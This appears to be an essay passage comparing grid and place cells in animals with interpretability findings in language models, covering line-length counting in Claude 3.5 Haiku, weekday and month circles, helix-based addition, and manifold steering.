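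Carpenter and Barry (2016), in *Distorted Grids as a Spatial Label and Metric*, distinguish between using grids as a label, which identifies a place, and as a metric, which gives the distance and direction between places. Distortion affects these uses differently. Suppose that every module's phase advances at half the normal rate between steps 30 and 40 of the corridor. Each place still has its own combination of phases, so place cells that have learned these combinations work as well as before. But subtracting the phases at step 30 from those at step 40 gives a distance of five steps instead of ten.

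A distorted room is therefore close to a natural intervention test, because it disturbs the match between steps in phase and distances on the floor but can leave every place with its own label. If animals use grid cells as a metric, they should misjudge distances where their grids are distorted. Ginosar and colleagues cite a study that tested people's spatial memory in a trapezoid and found distortions in the same parts of the room where rats' grids are distorted. However, the converging walls might have affected the people's memory and the rats' grids independently, and nobody has directly linked the two.

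Experimenters could avoid that difficulty by using a room that stays the same while the grid changes. When they remove a wall between two boxes, each box at first keeps its own grid pattern, and the two patterns then merge over hours to weeks. An experimenter could record a rat's grid cells throughout this period and regularly test how well the rat judges distances across the line where the wall stood. Rats would probably improve with practice anyway, so the experimenter would need to check whether each rat's errors followed the changing mismatch in its own grid.

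## Units in artificial networks that jointly encode a variable

In an artificial neural network, a researcher can read every unit's activity and every connection's weight, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. Experimenters cannot yet rewire a rat's grid cells without altering the rest of its brain. Artificial networks also contain tuned populations. For example, a language model may encode a quantity with many features, each active over a range of values. Later layers might respond to each feature separately, as they would to a set of detectors, or they might use the geometry of the whole set.

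### Features and how researchers find them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called an activation, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. An activation corresponds to a population state, so it is a point in an activity space.

In the simplest case, a feature is a property of the text that has its own direction in this space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more active the feature is, and a weighted sum of the numbers in the list measures it. Unlike a tuned cell, which is a single unit, a feature therefore usually involves many units, each of which contributes to many features.

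Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. It converts an activation x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. It then adds up one direction for each non-zero entry, scaled by that entry. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

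‖x − zD‖² + λR(z)

The rows of D are the directions, so zD is the reconstructed activation and the first term is the squared error. R(z) is a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and plotting its average value against a quantity such as age or temperature gives a tuning curve.

### Counting the characters in a line

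Some text breaks its lines at a fixed width. To predict where the breaks fall, a language model has to track the current line's length, although its input consists of tokens, not characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this. In the paper's main example, a line can hold 50 characters and has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. If the sentence calls for "tin" instead, which fits, the model predicts "tin".

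Gurnee and colleagues found ten features early in the network that are tuned to the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active. The tuning curves widen as the count rises, as also happens in animals' perception of number. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells on a track.

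A single weighted sum of the activation also predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages followed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. As with the population vector, being able to recover the count does not show what form the code takes.

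The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, 150 counts would either sit too close together to tell apart or stretch so far that the highest counts had enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct, but as two counts move apart, the similarity of their activations falls, then rises a little, then falls again. Distance in this activity space therefore matches difference in length only over short ranges.

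To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers set the activation to zero in the dimensions that contain it. Predictions got much worse when a line break came next and hardly changed otherwise. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes the same kind of test on a small network during training. Erasing the dimensions had no effect at first but mattered more as the curve formed.

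In a more precise experiment on the aluminium example, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. This changed whether the model predicted a break, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

These interventions show that the model uses the count, but the detector view also predicts their results. Like stimulating MT cells in a monkey, they put the network into the state for one value when another is correct. The weights that read the curve provide better evidence on relations.

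### Comparing the count with the width

The model also has to represent the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found a second family of tuned features, at the tokens that end each line, that indicate how long that line was. The two quantities are then combined by an attention head, a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head transforms the activations of an earlier and a later token with its own weights, which gives two lists of numbers. It then takes their dot product by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The higher this score, the more information the head carries over from the earlier token.

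Several heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, align each count with a slightly larger width. Before this transformation, a count and a width are most similar when they are equal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterward, they are most similar when the width is a few characters larger, with a similarity close to 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

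A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose that the counts lie on a circle, with 2 degrees for each character, and that the widths lie on the same circle. If a head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, its score is

cos(2 × (characters remaining) − 10°)

The score is highest when five characters remain, whether the line of text is 50 characters wide or 80. If the values lay on a straight line instead of a circle, the head could only multiply the two lengths. A count of 45 would then score 2,250 with a width of 50 and 3,600 with a width of 80, even though five characters remain in the first case and 35 in the second.

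One head's score is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because it is the same for zero as for ten. A head that turned the counts by 30 degrees would give different scores for the two, 0.87 and 0.98. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets. One of them alone cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but their combined output covers the whole range evenly.

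The fly's steering circuit makes almost the same calculation when it compares a shifted copy of the heading with the goal. If a steering neuron squares the sum of its heading input h and its goal input g, the result is h² + 2hg + g². Summed over the neurons, the middle term is twice the dot product of the two patterns. In both systems, one fixed shift works from every starting point. Haiku keeps the width at an earlier token while it computes the count at the current one, so the two patterns exist at the same time and Facchin's objection about states that never coexist doesn't apply. The fly uses its shifts to choose between left and right, while Haiku uses its shifts to estimate a distance.

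A defender of the detector view could still describe a boundary head as a list of links between features. Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the mechanism in that form, as a strong link between a feature for "35 to 50 characters so far" and one for "the previous line had 40 to 60". They think the two descriptions are equally true, but say the list comes with a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple operation into many pieces.

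The list also leaves out a constraint on the activations. A table with a separate score for every pair of count and width would have 150 × 150 = 22,500 entries. If the widths occupy six dimensions, as the counts do, the head must set all those scores with only 6 × 6 = 36 numbers. It can succeed only if the activations are already arranged so that a single transformation moves every count a few characters along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues note that most curves that bend sharply don't allow this.

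If someone exchanged the activations for 30 and 90 characters, each count would still have its own activation, but retraining the head could not fully repair the damage, because 36 numbers are too few to correct two counts without disturbing the other 148. Gurnee and colleagues did not run this test, but its outcome is fairly predictable from the weights. The offset between the two activations also represents a relation between the two lengths, a feature Shea found missing in the example of the two eyes. The line-counting mechanism is therefore a good candidate for a map even on a strict definition.

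The last step is closer to a set of detectors. The model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly separate dimensions, so a weighted sum can determine whether the word fits. On real text, such a sum distinguished breaks from other tokens well but not perfectly, scoring 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to make the model err. Some of the heads that count characters find the start of the line by attending to the last line break, but in listings of changes to computer code they also attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example shifted these heads' attention away from the break, and the model stopped predicting a new line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect.

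### Detectors that the method creates

A sparse autoencoder can find detectors where the network has none. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with points spread evenly around a circle. Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features each cut the circle into arcs, with each feature active on its own arc. The circle has no natural divisions, but splitting it among more features, each active less often, slightly reduces the training loss. The ten tuned features in Haiku look like detectors, but they could also be a product of the autoencoder.

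Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can use a small, fixed group of directions that span the space containing the curve and are all active together, in proportions that change along the curve. Or it can "tile" the curve with features that each cover one stretch. They found that autoencoders trained on language models mix the two. Some features cover needlessly narrow ranges, others overlap, and the result looks more like a collection of local detectors than a single structure.

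Finding tuned features in a language model is weaker evidence for detectors than finding tuned cells in a brain. A V1 cell has its own output fibre, so later areas can respond to it separately. An autoencoder's feature is part of an analyst's description of the network, and the network may contain nothing that responds to that feature separately. Gurnee and colleagues found that autoencoders of three different sizes divided the counts in Haiku in much the same way. This shows that the division is stable, but not that later layers use it.

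Bhalla and colleagues also recovered whole curves from the fragments by looking for features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This is like reconstructing a rat's enclosure from which of the rat's place cells fire together, without knowing any cell's preferred place.

### Circles of weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues had earlier recombined fragments by grouping features with similar directions (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two fairly small language models, one group contained the days of the week and another the months, each arranged in order around a circle.

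Engels and colleagues asked whether such a circle is one feature or several simpler ones. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that are never active together, like separate features for breeds of dog. The dog-breed features are a list of detectors, while the weekday circle scored as much less reducible than most groups. But they acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, so it can't show whether the network uses the circle.

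To find out, the researchers gave models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly, and Llama answered 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the day in the question to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the other day's entire activation. When they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the position's angle around the circle.

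GPT-2 has the same circles, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions, about as many as guessing would produce. These circles illustrate why Artiga wanted evidence that a network uses a correspondence and doesn't merely contain one. Philosophers who write about language models, such as Mallory, now draw similar distinctions.

Even in Mistral and Llama, changing a day's position on the circle shows only that the circle encodes which day the question mentions. The model might add two days by rotating that position around the circle, as the shift circuit does with headings, or it might use the circle as a list of seven positions and do the addition some other way.

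### Adding numbers

Language models seem to do ordinary addition by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. On the circle with a period of 10, each number is 36 degrees further round than the one before. Adding 6, at 216 degrees, to 8, at 288 degrees, gives 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14, and the other circles supply the rest of the answer.

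Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching, which means inserting an activation from one run of a network into another run. While a model called GPT-J worked on a sum, they patched in a different first number. Inserting the full activation for the new number raised the score of the new answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the part that fitted the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a smooth curve without circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't just reflect how flexible a helix is. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations.

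Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using ordinary arithmetic rather than on the 12-month circle. Asked what month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

The evidence comes from patching between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues inserted part of the activation from "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Inserting an activation from a question about months into an addition problem gave the expected sum, sometimes with an extra 100, more than 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, even though they would be the same point on a 12-month circle. The circle of months is present where the question names the month. At the end of the question, where the model does the sum, the circle doesn't appear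 until several layers after the sum is complete.

So the model's representations of the months correspond structurally to the calendar, but its addition doesn't use that correspondence. A table that turned 12 positions into 12 numbers would work just as well. Feucht and colleagues caution that their result may not extend to other models. They also did not test questions about how far apart two months are, which the model might answer by using the circle directly.

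The network does, however, calculate with the number circles. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Setting these 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero left it at 86%.

Each of these neurons belongs to a circle with a particular period, and each multiplies two weighted sums of its input. Multiplication is what rotation requires:

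cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one of the two sums and the number of steps from the other. One neuron, for example, combines a signal for hours that are multiples of five with a signal for steps that are one more than a multiple of five, so it looks like a detector for certain combinations. Each neuron also adds a vector to the activation. The vector's direction is fixed, and its length is set by how active the neuron is. For each period, the vectors add up to one that points to the correct sum on that period's circle. Llama does this addition itself, whereas Georgopoulos and colleagues had to calculate their population vector, and nobody knew whether the brain did so too.

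The different periods work together like the nested code for grid modules. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to 6, 16, June and 06:00, like the cells Facchin compares to a dot standing for both Paris and Rome. Neurons with longer periods distinguish 6 from 16, and those with shorter periods make the answer more precise. When Feucht and colleagues silenced the two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right one.

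They also used directions found in addition problems alone to change the sum in questions about months. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The method worked for months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to make the circular part of the activation ten times its usual size, so these directions may not capture everything the later layers use.

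### Steering along a curve or across it

Steering changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations, often in a straight line from one value towards another. If the values lie on a curve, the straight line leaves it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curve.

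One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. Moving the activation along a curve from one day to another made the model's probabilities pass through the days between in order. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not next to each other, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day. The monkeys in Nichols and Newsome's experiment usually averaged two directions of motion, but mixing two days along a straight line did not reliably produce a day between them.

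Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how far the steered outputs were from the model's unsteered outputs. For weekdays, the distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, and for ages it was 5.21 and 13.49. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that straight-line steering takes a model's outputs further from the intended ones. Steering along the curve requires an average activation for each labelled value, but Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, describe a version that doesn't need these averages.

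Distances along the curve also correlated with distances between the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the activations shapes the model's behaviour. But they steered at layer 28 of 32, where little processing remains before the output. If the model gives Thursday and Saturday some probability when the answer is Friday, the activations for the three days must be similar at that stage. These activations could form an organised family in Shea's sense, in which similar states have similar effects although nothing compares them.

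Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering at layer 2 of the same model. As they moved the activation round the weekday circle at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states and the stretches between them are only the researchers' interpolation.

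Engels and colleagues found signs of a continuous circle when adding "very early" or "very late" to a day shifted its activation towards the day before or the day after. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues steered halfway from one day to the next and asked the model what time a train would leave, its answer changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

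The parts of the circle between days did not represent uncertainty either. When a sentence didn't specify whether a flight was on Monday or Wednesday, the activation usually stayed on the line from the circle's centre to one of the two days, but moved closer to the centre. This resembles Barlow's idea that the strength of a cell's response signals how certain it is that the cell's feature is present.

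Seven separate states could still form a map, just as a diagram of an underground line is useful without showing anything between stations. That would depend on whether later layers use the order of the seven days, and for addition in Llama-3.1-8B they apparently don't. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays might be unusual because they already come in seven distinct values. Length, temperature and position have no such natural steps.

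### Networks that track position

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car drives back and forth in a valley. The activations for different positions of the car lay on a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the network's frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the car looked blurred or ambiguous and then jumped to its destination. The curve nearly closes on itself because the network has similar activations for the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other. The straight-line distance between these activations therefore understates how far apart the two ends are on the track.

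Other researchers have trained networks on path integration to see whether they develop the same kinds of cells as animals. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported units with grid-like responses, and Banino and colleagues found similar units at about the same time. Nobody had built the grids in, so the results seemed to show that a grid is a natural way to track position.

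Later work made this less clear. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) produced grid-like units in networks that navigate by sight, but only with suitable training settings. They also found grid-like behaviour in networks with no memory doing tasks unrelated to space. They took this as a sign that grids are an effective code in general, but it also means that grid-like units don't show that a network is tracking position. In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) argued that grid-like units depended on particular design choices, so their appearance was weaker evidence about path integration than earlier papers had claimed.

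*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews later work and is more optimistic about path integration. A network optimized only to encode position efficiently can develop hexagonal grids, but the grids don't line up with one another. When the network also has to do path integration, they line up, as grids within a module do in the brain. Standard networks of this kind have tended to produce a single module. Designers built the division into some models with several modules, though the title of a 2023 paper, *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells*, indicates that its network developed several.

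In the continuous attractors that theorists design by hand, cells that respond to both position and direction push the bump of activity across the grid, much as the shifting neurons push the bump round the fly's compass. The review notes that none of the studies it covers has reported this mechanism in a trained network. The trained networks may move from state to state in some other way, even though their units have the right tuning curves.

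Lepperød and colleagues (2023), cited in *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), report that simulated animals tracked their position with "toroidal cells", units whose joint activity forms a torus, and not with grid cells. An experimenter who looked only for grid-like tuning curves could therefore study the wrong units.
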